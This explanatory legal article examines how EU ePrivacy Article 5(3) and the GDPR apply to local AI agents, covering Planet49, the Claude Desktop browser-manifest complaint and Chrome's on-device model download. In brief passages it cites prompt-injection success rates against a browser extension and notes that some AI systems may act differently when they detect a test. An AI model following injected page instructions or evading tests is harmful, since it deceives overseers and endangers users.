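# Legal limits on what AI agents and their tooling may do on user devices

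## The European rule on reading and writing to a user's device

A local agent is an AI system that a person installs on a laptop or phone, where it can read files, run commands and operate other programs. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Two European Union laws affect what such software may do. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive restricts storing and reading information on people's devices; most Europeans know it only through the cookie banners on websites. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations do with data about identifiable people. The legislators who wrote Article 5(3) in 2002 had cookies and spyware in mind, but the rule also covers installed software because its wording doesn't mention cookies, spyware, websites or browsers.

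### The parts of a local agent

Engineers split an agent into a model and a "harness", the program that connects the model to the world. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, about four million lines, and found the same seven subsystems in each harness: the loop that alternates between the model's output and real actions, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the permission controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and the extensions. "Tooling" is a broader term that also includes the installer, the updater and the telemetry, the data a program sends to its maker about how it is used.

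The model usually runs on its maker's servers. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, but according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, it sends every prompt and receives the model's output over the network. The user installs the client program, which is ordinary software that Anthropic finished before the user first opened it. The client also connects to Anthropic to record latency, reliability and usage patterns, and to Sentry, an outside service, to log errors. Both connections are on by default for people who use Anthropic's own interface to the model, but users can turn each one off.

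An updater checks for new versions and can run separately from telemetry. In OpenClaw, another agent that runs on the user's own machine, the general "do not track" setting turns off feature statistics but not the daily update check, so a user who wants no automatic contact has to change a second setting. A browser bridge, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, lets the agent work with web pages. Claude Code logs each message, tool use and result in a plaintext file in the user's home folder, where it stays for 30 days unless the user changes the period.

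All of that is fixed code. It does the same thing on every machine with the same settings, and the maker knows in advance what it will do. The agent's actual work is different. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic wrote the tools that open files and run commands, but the model produced the instruction to open a particular file at run time, from the user's request and the results of the previous step.

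Some actions involve both the model and fixed code. When the model chooses to edit a file, fixed code in the client first copies the old version so that the user can undo the change. Fixed code also produces permission prompts, but whether the user sees one depends on the mode. In manual mode, the client asks before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so a file may change without the client asking the user. Written instructions to the model are weaker than either of these checks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) treats an instruction in a project file as only a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox as an operating-system boundary.

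The share of fixed code varies widely between products. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness Barbaste and colleagues examined, has roughly 100 lines of code and one tool, the command line. Nearly everything it does to a disk comes from the model's choices. Claude Code has 43 tools and a good deal of code that runs whether or not the model calls it.

### The text of Article 5(3)

The rule is in the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, formally *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). It covers "the storing of information, or the gaining of access to information already stored" on the terminal equipment of a subscriber or user. With two exemptions, member states may allow either act only if that person "has given his or her consent" after receiving "clear and comprehensive information", including information about the purposes of the processing.

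The rule covers any "information", whether or not it is secret or about a person. Either storing information or gaining access to it is enough, so the rule covers a program that writes a file and never reads it back, as well as a program that reads a file somebody else put there.

However, the sentence restricts "the storing" and "the gaining of access" without specifying who does either. The omission hardly matters for websites, because the site or one of its partners obviously set the cookie. But it is very important when an agent writes a file at its user's request, and much of the disagreement about agents stems from it.

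The current wording dates from 2009. The original 2002 text applied to "the use of electronic communications networks" to store or read information, and gave people only a right to refuse. The European Union's *Directive 2009/136/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) replaced that right with a consent requirement and dropped the reference to using a network. Recital 65 of the directive (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) gives a reason for the wider protection: users need it whether spyware arrives by download or on a CD or USB key. A maker of installed software therefore cannot argue that the rule covers only what a web server does remotely.

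"Terminal equipment" is the legal term for the user's connected device. The ePrivacy Directive does not define it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, uses a definition from a 2008 directive in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023). That definition covers equipment connected directly or indirectly to a public telecommunications network to send, process or receive information. Laptops and phones easily qualify. Connected household devices also qualify, under a passage of the EU's later Data Act that Prighter's *Recital 36* reproduces. According to the same passage, the ePrivacy Directive protects the device's processing and storage capacity as well as the information on it.

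The rule may apply to an agent's task on a user's device but not to the same task in a data centre. Claude Code on the web, for example, runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, so the files it writes there are stored on Anthropic's equipment.

Article 5(3) protects the "subscriber or user". A user is a natural person, whether at home or at work. A subscriber may be a company, and the directive expressly protects companies' legitimate interests too. When an agent runs on an employer's laptop, the employer and the employee may therefore both be entitled to consent, and Article 5(3) does not specify which of them must give it.

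The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, which since 2018 has meant the GDPR. The GDPR requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 66 of the 2009 directive adds that people may express consent through the settings of a browser "or other application", where this is technically possible and effective. People could in principle consent through an agent's settings screen, though later Court of Justice case law makes it hard to rely on a setting that the maker switched on in advance.

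The first exemption covers technical steps whose "sole purpose" is to send a communication over a network. The 2002 version also covered steps that merely facilitated the sending, so the legislators narrowed this exemption as well. The second, the strictly necessary exemption, has three conditions: the service must be an information society service (broadly, a commercial service supplied online at the recipient's request), the user must have "explicitly requested" it, and the storage or access must be strictly necessary for the provider to supply it. Most of the practical questions about telemetry depend on how narrowly "strictly" is interpreted. Neither exemption mentions usefulness to the maker or provides a general balancing test.

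Recital 24 of the directive explains the rule's purpose by describing users' devices, and any information on them, as "part of the private sphere of the users", who are entitled to protection under the European Convention on Human Rights. It warns that spyware, web bugs and "hidden identifiers" can enter a device without the user's knowledge, and says they should be allowed only for legitimate purposes and "with the knowledge of the users concerned". On this view, entering the device is itself the intrusion, whatever information is on it. Recital 25 accepts, however, that cookies can be "a legitimate and useful tool". Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and recital 24 was important in the leading case.

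### Planet49

That case is *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände — Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH*, usually called Planet49. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, decided it in 2019.

Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery in September 2013. Entrants gave their name and address and saw two checkboxes. The first, which was empty, allowed sponsors to contact them, and a link opened a list of 57 companies. The second, which was already ticked, allowed Planet49 to set cookies so that an analytics service called Remintrex could track their behaviour on advertising partners' websites and target advertising accordingly. Entrants had to tick the first box but could untick the second.

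A German federation of consumer organisations sued for an injunction. The appeal court in Frankfurt accepted the second box because users would realise they could remove the tick. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had doubts and referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The CJEU held that a pre-ticked box is not consent. The court reasoned that an "indication" of someone's wishes implies active behaviour, and leaving a box ticked is passive. Nobody can establish objectively whether a person who left the box ticked agreed to it, or even noticed it. The court also reasoned that companies could no longer presume agreement after legislators replaced the right to refuse with a consent requirement in 2009. The result was the same under the older data protection directive and under the GDPR, whose recital 32 expressly rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as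 consent.

As a fallback, Planet49 argued that pressing the button to enter the lottery showed agreement to everything on the page. The court rejected this because consent must be specific, so a company cannot infer it from a person's wish to do something else. This may be the part of the judgment that matters most for agents. Installing a program, or typing a request into it, shows that the user wants the program to work, but by the court's reasoning it does not show consent to storage for the maker's other purposes.

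The German court had also asked whether it matters if the information is personal data. The question hardly arose on the facts, because the cookies contained a number that Planet49 linked to each entrant's registration details, and the company accepted that it was processing personal data. The CJEU still answered that the protection applies "regardless of whether or not it is personal data", because Article 5(3) refers to "information" without qualification and recital 24 covers any information on the device. This answer forms part of the ruling, so it is hard to dismiss as a passing remark. The court also held that, before they consent, users must be told how long the cookies operate and whether third parties can get access to them.

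Consent must be freely given, and under the GDPR, courts assessing this must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. Users had to tick the first box to enter the lottery, but the judges declined to consider whether that consent was freely given because the German court had not asked. The same unresolved question would arise if a maker refused to let its agent run until the user accepted telemetry.

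### The GDPR, and the order of the two tests

The GDPR protects the person whom data describe, wherever the data are. Unlike Article 5(3), it applies only to personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It also allows more justifications than Article 5(3), which offers only consent and two narrow exemptions. Under the GDPR, the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, can rely on any of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the controller's own legitimate interests where the person's interests do not override them.

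Suppose an agent writes a random installation number to disk at first launch and later sends it to the developer with its usage reports. Some real products do something similar. *Install ID*, from oh-my-pi's project documentation, describes a random identifier that the program creates on first use and keeps across sessions so that the server can recognise duplicate reports. Gemini CLI keeps a similar number in a file in the user's home folder, according to Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI* analysis. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* page lists the number as part of all telemetry data, though telemetry is off by default and goes where the user directs it.

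The device rule applies first. Writing the number to the device counts as storing information, even though the number is random and contains no information about anyone, so the maker needs consent or an exemption at that point. When the program later reads the file to report the number, it gains access to stored information, and the maker needs consent or an exemption for that too. The legal basis for each act may differ, because a number that the service needs to run on the device might be unnecessary in a usage report.

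The GDPR applies only then, and only if the number is personal data in the maker's hands. On its own, the number identifies an installation. But when Gemini CLI's telemetry is turned on, it also includes the email address of a logged-in user, and a number recorded with an email address plainly relates to an identifiable person. The maker then needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for whatever it does with the data, and must give the user the explanations the GDPR requires.

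A maker must satisfy the GDPR and Article 5(3) separately. A legitimate interest in counting its installations could be enough under the GDPR, but Article 5(3) has no such ground, so the maker may have broken the law at first launch, before any data left the machine. A maker that never links the number to a person may have no obligations under the GDPR and still have needed consent to write it to the device.

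### Directive and national law

The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies. The ePrivacy Directive is addressed to member states, and companies must comply with the provision each state has passed to implement it. In Germany, that is section 25 of the TDDDG, the act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services. In Ireland, where many large US technology companies have their European headquarters, it is in the regulations numbered S.I. 336/2011.

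National laws can lag behind the directive. When Planet49 ran its lottery, four years after the EU adopted the consent rule, Germany's Telemedia Act still let a provider build pseudonymous profiles of users for advertising unless the user objected.

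## The case for asking consent before an agent reads or writes

People who read Article 5(3) strictly start from recital 24, which treats a person's device as part of their private sphere. On that view, a software maker needs permission to leave something on the device or take information from it, even if what it leaves or takes is small, useful or harmless. The maker can go ahead without asking only if one of the two exemptions applies.

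Alexander Hanff, a privacy consultant in Malta, holds this view in full. On his blog, That Privacy Guy, he describes Article 5(3) as the provision that puts the right to private life in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights into practice on people's devices. The EDPB agrees with him about how much the rule covers. But Hanff's argument also depends on every covered act needing consent, which the EDPB has not said.

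### How the EDPB defines storage and access

The EDPB published its Guidelines 2/2023 as a draft in November 2023 and adopted the final version on 7 October 2024 (in Danish, *Retningslinjer 2/2023 om det tekniske anvendelsesområde for artikel 5, stk. 3*, 2024). The EDPB reads Article 5(3) as applying even if the user didn't start the storage or access, or even know about it. The device can also be offline at the time, as long as it has a network interface.

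Storage means placing information on any physical medium in the device, and the EDPB sets no minimum size or duration. Working memory counts, and the EDPB does not rule out a processor's cache. Companies usually store information by instructing software on the device to generate it. The EDPB treats the company as having initiated that storage directly, regardless of who created or installed the software, so a maker has a weak defence in the fact that the user installed the program.

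However, the EDPB also accepts that some storage is outside Article 5(3), such as information that users store themselves. The two positions are hard to reconcile for an agent. If a user asks Claude Code to create a file, Anthropic's client writes it at the user's request. The Guidelines don't discuss agents, so they don't settle whether the user or the client stored the file.

A company gains access when it takes steps to obtain information from the device, usually by instructing the device to send it. One of the EDPB's examples is a company that distributes software which then calls an API (an interface through which programs make requests to a server) over the network. Most local agents work this way. When Claude Code reads a source file and sends the contents to a model on Anthropic's servers, then under the EDPB's interpretation Anthropic gains access to stored information, even though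 the user wrote the file and asked for the work.

The company that gives the instruction can be different from the one that receives the information. The EDPB mentions software development kits, packages of ready-made code that an app's maker builds into the app and that may send data to someone else. An agent that sends its error reports to an outside service fits this description.

The definition of access excludes an installed application's use of local files, contacts or the camera strictly inside the device. Article 5(3) applies once that information, or anything derived from it, leaves the device. An agent whose model runs entirely on a laptop could therefore read every file there without triggering the rule. If it summarised a folder and sent only the summary to its maker, the rule would apply, because the EDPB also treats results that software produces locally as stored information.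 The exclusion covers only reading, so a file that the agent writes still counts as storage.

The EDPB takes a similarly wide view of unique identifiers. Some companies take an email address or phone number, hash it on the device (turn it into a fixed code), and use the code to recognise the same person across different data sets. The EDPB considers the rule applicable even though users typed in the address or number themselves, because the device holds it briefly and the company's software then instructs the device to send the result. The same reasoning would apply to an agent maker that derived an installation number from a login email.

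All of this concerns which conduct Article 5(3) covers. The EDPB says three times that it is not analysing the exemptions, and that conduct within Article 5(3) does not always require consent. It leaves the need for consent to be assessed case by case under national law. The Guidelines therefore support the claim that sending a user's file to a model is "access", but do not establish whether the user must first agree to it.

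The guidelines are also not binding, although authorities and courts take account of them. The law firm Covington, in *EDPB issues draft guidelines on technical scope of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), called the draft's interpretation "extremely broad" and thought it arguably went beyond the plain meaning of "storing" and "accessing". The final version changed little, and the commentary in Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that this reading may have unintended consequences. The criticism is more persuasive for information that a processor holds in a cache for a fraction of a second, which few people would call "stored", than for a file on a disk, which is stored in the ordinary sense. The directive has no exception for small files.

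### The Claude Desktop manifest

Hanff's main example is the native messaging manifest, a short text file. Browsers normally keep extensions in a sandbox, which prevents them from running other programs on the computer. Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome, Edge and Brave, allow an exception called native messaging. A program makes itself available to extensions by putting a manifest in a folder that the browser checks. The manifest gives the program's location and lists the extensions that may start it. When a listed extension makes a request, the browser starts the program, which runs outside the sandbox with the user's own permissions.

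In April 2026, while debugging his own native messaging helper, Hanff found a manifest in Brave's folder that he had not put there. He described it in *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, on That Privacy Guy. The manifest pointed to a helper program inside Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, and authorised three extensions. Hanff had installed the app on his Mac but none of the extensions.

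On a second Mac he found seven identical manifests, in the folders for Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. Only Chrome and Brave appeared in that machine's applications folder. The app had created folders for browsers that weren't there, so anyone who later installed one of them would find the authorisation already in place.

The evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the files is strong. The app's logs listed 31 completed rounds of installation. macOS attaches a tag showing which program wrote a file, and the manifests Hanff checked had the same tag as the app's log. The manifests dated from December 2025 and January 2026, but the app had last rewritten them on 16 April. Hanff concluded that it rewrites them at every launch, so a user who deletes one gets it back.

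In his later complaint to Malta's data protection authority, published on That Privacy Guy, he counted 18 write events between 9 March and 27 April and said the manifest was 411 bytes. The text he printed in his first post is exactly 411 bytes long.

Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) reported that users on several social networks had confirmed the finding. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reported that Noah Kenney, a security researcher at the firm Digital 520, also confirmed it but rejected the word "spyware". Kenney has a point, because by Hanff's own account the helper does nothing until one of the three extensions calls it.

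Hanff replies that a dormant permission still adds risk. He cites Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, in which attacks using hidden instructions on web pages succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. His list of what the bridge could do once active, such as acting on sites where the user is logged in, comes from the documentation for Claude Code, a separate product with its own manifest. These disputes affect how serious the conduct was, but on the strict reading Hanff's argument doesn't depend on how they are resolved.

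Most of Article 5(3) is easy to apply here. The manifest is information, the Mac is terminal equipment, and writing a file to its disk is storage. Fixed code from Anthropic wrote the same files to the same folders each time, so an AI model's choices are not at issue. Nobody gained access merely because the file was there, since it stayed on the Mac and a browser that consults it uses the information locally. The alleged breach therefore concerns storage, unless an extension later uses the bridge to send page contents to Anthropic.

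Hanff says Claude Desktop showed him no consent request during installation, at first launch or in normal use. He had chosen to install the app, but in Planet49 the CJEU refused to infer consent to one thing from a person's decision to do another.

The exemption for transmitting a communication over a network doesn't fit, because the manifest only prepares a connection between two programs on the same computer. The strictly necessary exemption is more plausible, but it depends on which service the user explicitly requested. Someone who wanted only a desktop chat app can use it without any link to a browser, while someone who has installed Anthropic's extension in Chrome and wants it to work with the app does need a manifest in Chrome's folder. A manifest in Opera's folder on a Mac without Opera doesn't seem necessary for any service the user requested.

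On the facts he reports, Hanff has a good argument about most of the seven files. Some of his other claims are weaker. He argues that placing the helper program on the device was itself a breach, but the helper was part of the app he chose to install. He also counts each rewrite of a file as a separate breach. The EDPB sets no minimum duration for storage, which gives this claim some support, but the Guidelines don't say how to count repeated writes of an identical file.

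Anthropic seems to have made no public reply in the first days. Malwarebytes could not find one on 22 April, and eWeek still reported none on 27 April. Hanff sent a cease-and-desist notice, reproduced in *Media coverage since the initial post* on That Privacy Guy, in which he gave the company 72 hours to remove the manifests and stop installing them before the user had installed the matching extension. According to his complaint, the writes continued.

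Antiy, a Chinese security company, wrote in June that Anthropic had since added an authorisation switch to the product but left the underlying permission model in place (Antiy CERT, *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels*, 2026). Antiy did not give a version number or say whether the switch was on by default. A switch that is off until the user turns it on could record consent, whereas one that is already on would resemble the pre-ticked box in Planet49.

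Antiy also suggested that Anthropic may have chosen the original design to spare users extra setup and authorisation pop-ups. Convenience is not one of the exemptions, and Hanff proposed a design that would need no extra pop-up, in which the app writes the manifest only after the user installs the extension, and only for that browser. If that works, the earlier writes were not strictly necessary. No authority or court has decided whether they were lawful.

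### Chrome's 4 GB model

In May 2026 Hanff made the same argument about a file roughly ten million times larger. In *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, on That Privacy Guy, he reported that Chrome had downloaded, without users' permission, Gemini Nano, a Google language model that runs on the user's computer. The file, "weights.bin", is in a folder named "OptGuideOnDeviceModel", which few users would connect with an AI model.

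On 23 April, Hanff created a new Chrome profile for an automated audit of websites, and no human ever typed or clicked in it. According to the operating system's log of file events, Chrome created the model's folder the next day and moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome had also assessed the Mac's graphics memory and given the machine a performance class, which Hanff says it uses to decide which computers receive the model. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the same file on another Mac.

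A Google spokesperson defended the download in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, saying that the model powers scam detection and tools for developers without sending users' data to the cloud, and that it uninstalls itself when a device runs low on resources. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* reports Google's statement that users can turn the model off and remove it in Chrome's settings, after which Chrome will not download it again. Google had begun rolling out that control in February.

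This corrects Hanff's claim that deletion would last only if users changed Chrome's experimental flags, applied an enterprise policy or uninstalled the browser. Chrome does download the file again after a user deletes it by hand, according to Hanff and others, but the settings switch lets ordinary users stop this. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026) confirmed in August that the switch was available. It also reported that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to download the models, although they still occupy about 4 GB.

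Hanff writes in *Google quietly removes on-device AI privacy claim*, on That Privacy Guy, that "opt-out was never the legal standard". He is right about the rule since 2009, under which a switch that users can find after the download doesn't provide consent to it. Google therefore needs an exemption, and its best argument is probably that scam detection protects people while they use a browser they chose. But the user in Hanff's test profile had requested no AI feature, and Hanff says Chrome works without the model. Google could delay the download until somebody first uses a feature that needs the model.

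In the same post, Hanff noticed that Google had removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from the setting's description. He inferred that the promise was false, would soon be false, or was one that Google's lawyers did not want to defend. He had no evidence that the model had sent anybody's data. Even if it sent none, which would be a real privacy benefit, the 4 GB would still be storage. If it did send data, Google would also be gaining access.

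The two cases differ in ways that users may care about. Anthropic's app wrote into folders belonging to other companies' browsers, while Chrome used its own profile folder. Google's file takes up a noticeable part of a small disk, and Hanff estimates that delivering it emitted 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming it reached 100 million to a billion devices. Article 5(3) mentions neither folder ownership nor file size, so anyone who accepts the strict reading has to apply the same test to both cases.

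### Ordinary installers and updates

Applied consistently, the strict reading also covers ordinary software, which is a problem for it. An installer may write hundreds of files, and the program then adds settings, caches and logs. The EDPB says that distributing malware to a user's device counts as storage, and its definition of storage does not depend on whether the software is malicious. Installers and updates must therefore fall within Article 5(3) too. The problem is limited, because their makers may still have consent or an exemption, and a person who runs an installer has at least chosen to put that program on the device.

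Automatic updates are a harder case, and Hanff's Chrome evidence includes one. While Chrome was unpacking the AI model, it also unpacked an update to its list of revoked certificates, the digital credentials that websites use to prove their identity. Hanff complained that Chrome had handled a security update and a 4 GB model "as if they were equivalent". They are equivalent for the scope of Article 5(3), because both are information that Chrome stored without asking.

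Any difference has to come from the strictly necessary exemption. A browser needs a list of distrusted certificates to open websites safely, so the list is closely connected to what the user requested. Google can make a similar argument about scam detection, although the connection is weaker because browsers can open websites without an AI model. Neither the size of the download nor the word "security" is enough to determine whether the exemption applies.

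Hanff accepts that installing an extension can be the moment of consent, so he isn't calling for a prompt for every file, and he asked Anthropic to hold back the manifest only until then. He would let a program write what it needs for a feature the user has turned on, and require it to ask before writing anything else. Under this rule, most installers, many updates and much of an agent's work would need no extra prompt. A user who types "fix the failing tests", for example, has asked the agent to read the tests. The copies that Claude Code makes before each edit, and the session logs it keeps for 30 days, would need a separate justification, because the agent can fix the tests without them.

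But this more moderate position depends on the exemption that the EDPB left aside. That exemption covers only information society services, which are supplied online. A text editor that works entirely offline would struggle to qualify, so its maker might need consent to save the user's preferred font size, while an online agent could store the same preference under the exemption. The obvious way to avoid this odd result is to treat the editor's user as the one who stores the preference. Agent makers can then argue that their users, too, do the storing when they tell an agent to write a file.

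## The case against asking consent for each read and write

Critics of the strict reading, few of whom defend secret tracking, object that a rule best known for cookies now covers almost everything software does. They argue that asking permission for all of it would tire users without protecting them. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2023) warned that the EDPB's draft guidelines would extend Article 5(3) to "any use of software on a computer".

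Much of the criticism comes from companies the rule affects, or from their lawyers and trade associations. They answered the EDPB's public consultation in January 2024, and in 2026 they lobbied over the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposals of November 2025 to amend EU digital law. Some academics share their doubts about consent. Others supported the EDPB in the consultation, including Santos, Bielova and colleagues. Their *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 2/2023* welcomed the broad definitions, including the point that information counts as stored however briefly the device holds it.

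The common objection that the EDPB wrongly treats passive receipt of information as access does little to help agents. Ecommerce Europe's *Response to EDPB Guidelines 2/2023 on Art. 5(3) ePrivacy Directive* (2024) makes this objection. Websites receive each visitor's IP address and browser version automatically, and Germany's data protection authorities said in 2021 that this isn't access. But they did count using a script to read a device's properties and send them to a server as access. A local agent's client program also reads and sends information, so even the narrower German test would probably cover it.

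### Installation as a request

A person who installs a coding agent is asking for a program that reads and changes files. Nobody could describe every read and write in advance, and an agent that stopped to ask about each one would lose most of its usefulness. Users also expect the program to start quickly, stay up to date and undo its mistakes. Their request therefore arguably covers the cache, the updater and the backup copies, even if they have never heard of them.

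In *Response to public consultation on ePrivacy Guidelines of the EDPB*, Peter Craddock (2024) made a general version of this argument for organisations that wanted to stay anonymous. He asked the EDPB to confirm that a provider is "free to define a service the way it sees fit". He also wanted the strictly necessary exemption to cover the activities behind a service, from its conception to its delivery, and the use of what is learned from one user to improve the service for the next. Under that exemption, an agent's crash reports would have a good chance of qualifying, and its usage statistics might too.

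Craddock's most interesting legal point is that the EDPB's interpretation is hard to reconcile with telephone billing. Another article of the ePrivacy Directive lets telecoms companies use call data for billing. When someone dials a number, the phone stores it briefly and sends it to the operator, so under the EDPB's interpretation the operator gains access to stored information. The operator can't sensibly ask for consent, because a caller could refuse and phone for free. Craddock offers three possible solutions: "access" is narrower than the EDPB thinks, "strictly necessary" is wide enough to include getting paid, or the billing article is a separate exception. The last seems the most natural, since legislators wrote that article specifically for billing, but it wouldn't help agent makers.

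He also points out that national authorities disagree about what a service needs. By his account, the Finnish and Spanish authorities let websites use cookies without consent to manage the display of advertising, while the French authority requires consent for cookies that limit how often a visitor sees the same advertisement. A maker with users across the EU can't be sure which view applies to its agent.

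Supporters of a strict reading reply that a user who requests one function hasn't requested every function. The exemption depends on what the user "explicitly requested", and if providers could define the service as they liked, they could exempt almost anything. Hanff's complaint about the Claude Desktop manifests rests on the same point. Malwarebytes took a middle position. It thought a browser link would make sense for Claude Code, whose users hand over whole tasks, if the browsers were on the machine. But it didn't think Anthropic's likely wish to offer browser features widely excused installing the link silently.

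The installation argument works well for the reads and writes that carry out a task, and Hanff accepts much of it there. It is weaker for data that helps the maker improve the product, because the user's task would succeed without it. Undo copies are somewhere in between, because few users would want an agent that didn't keep them.

### Security and abuse

Someone who uses an agent to attack other people's computers won't agree to software that detects the attack. Craddock makes this argument about bots and hijacked devices, and calls consent "nonsensical" in those cases. He adds that explaining in detail how a company detects fraud could help fraudsters avoid detection.

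Honest users could also weaken security. ITI (2024), a trade association for technology companies, warned the EDPB that people might disable protective features without realising it. Some security services look for attacks by comparing activity across many customers, and they would struggle to ask for consent because they have no direct contact with the people whose devices they monitor.

Article 5(3) also has no exemption for legal obligations, although the GDPR lets a company process data when another law requires it to. Craddock argues that the EDPB's broad definitions make this gap serious, because a company with a legal duty to check something could still need the user's consent.

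Trade associations want legislators to relax the consent requirement. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, which 22 associations signed in May 2026, asks for no consent restrictions on "low-risk processing" such as security, fraud detection and functions that users request. It would also let companies rely on any of the GDPR's six legal bases for cookies and similar technologies. EuroISPA (2026), which represents internet service providers, wants explicit exemptions for fraud prevention and software updates. A joint position published by the Polish business confederation Lewiatan (2026) separates operational uses, such as security and analytics, from commercial personalisation, which would still need consent. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls the separate consent-centred regime for devices the "real structural problem".

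These requests are better evidence of what the industry wants than of what the law now allows. An association that asks for an explicit exemption for software updates evidently isn't confident that the existing one covers them. The joint statement also uses "low-risk" broadly, listing fraud detection alongside frequency capping, which limits how often a person sees an advertisement.

The strict side has a good reply to the secrecy objection, because a maker can disclose its security aims in general terms. Article 5(3) requires information about purposes but doesn't expressly require disclosure of detection rules or thresholds. A maker could tell users that its agent checks for stolen accounts, and which kinds of data it reads to do so, without explaining what triggers an alarm. Craddock's own proposal is close to this, since he asks the EDPB to let companies group many technologies under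 a few simple terms.

But someone who reads a general disclosure can still refuse, and an abuser will, so the maker needs the strictly necessary exemption. That exemption fits some checks better than others. Detecting a web page designed to take over the agent protects the service that the user requested, while checking whether a user is reselling access to an account mainly protects the maker. Craddock would reply that abuse can overload a service until legitimate customers can't use it, which is true of some abuse but not all. Makers can also look for misuse in the prompts that their servers receive, without reading anything more from the device, though the GDPR still governs that use.

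### Consent to steps that nobody can foresee

Consent has to be specific and informed, and people probably can't give that kind of consent to steps that an agent's model hasn't selected yet.

Mark Fenwick, Timo Minssen and Paulius Jurcys, two professors and a company lawyer, conclude that with AI agents, consent becomes "functionally obsolete", along with purpose limitation, the GDPR rule that ties data to the purposes a company stated when collecting them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published their article, *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, in September 2026. National Law Review had published an open version, *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws*, in August. In one example from the open version, an agent told to "map regional market sentiment" picks its own websites, so the company running it can't know in advance whether it will collect personal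 data. In another, an agent starts by counting steps from a fitness tracker and later infers burnout or a heart condition.

That conclusion is too strong. The paper says an agent cannot pause mid-task to check whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, but agents can pause, as Claude Code does in manual mode. The paper's argument also applies only to what the model chooses, not to fixed code such as telemetry. It also mentions a counter-argument from defenders of existing law, who think a company can cover the model's choices by declaring a broad objective at the outset. This may satisfy the rule on purposes, but a user who agrees to "whatever the task requires" learns little about which files will leave the laptop.

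Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) expect that asking for consent at every decision would probably fail, because cookie banners have taught people to click without thinking. Their paper, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026 at which 30 experts discussed agents. Klonick (2025), in *Ban Cookie Banners*, criticizes the banners more harshly, arguing that they obscure information and make surveillance seem normal. Both works draw on experience with websites, so they give a reason to expect that people would also click through agents' requests without thinking, but they don't measure whether this happens.

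Even carefully considered consent can become outdated during a task. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, fails to get a table and tries another. The first provider still has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, other agents working on the same task may continue anyway. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, UK regulators also worry about "action bundling", where an agent quickly performs a series of steps that a person would normally decide on separately.

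The person who consents may not be the one harmed. An employee who clicks "allow" might send a client's confidential documents to a model, and the client or the employer would bear the loss. Article 5(3) protects the subscriber and user of the device, so it gives the client no say. The employer can't easily shift responsibility to someone else. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that an organisation deploying an autonomous agent remains fully accountable for the risks.

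People who find these problems serious would rather place duties on makers than rely on users' consent. The law could require makers to publish a list of all the data that leaves the device, with the destination and purpose of each item. Malwarebytes noted in April 2026 that Anthropic had published no detailed specification of this kind for its browser bridge. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance on agents, also from February, takes a similar approach to organisations that use them. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that these organisations need to understand which sources an agent consults, which tools it calls and which data remain at the end.

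Outside auditors could then record an agent's network traffic and compare it with the published list, which few users could do themselves. Jenkins and colleagues think such auditing must be continuous. Updates and new tools can change an agent after an audit, and some systems may behave differently when they detect a test. Fenwick, Minssen and Jurcys favour controls that operate while the agent runs, and local processing wherever feasible.

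The strict reading gives companies little incentive to process data locally. Craddock argues that if both intrusive and privacy-friendly methods need consent, companies have little reason to choose the friendlier one. Chrome, for example, can detect scams with Gemini Nano, a model that runs on the device. A cloud-based detector would need much less storage on the device but would receive the user's data. Article 5(3) requires consent or an exemption either way, so any legal incentive to choose the local model has to come from the GDPR.

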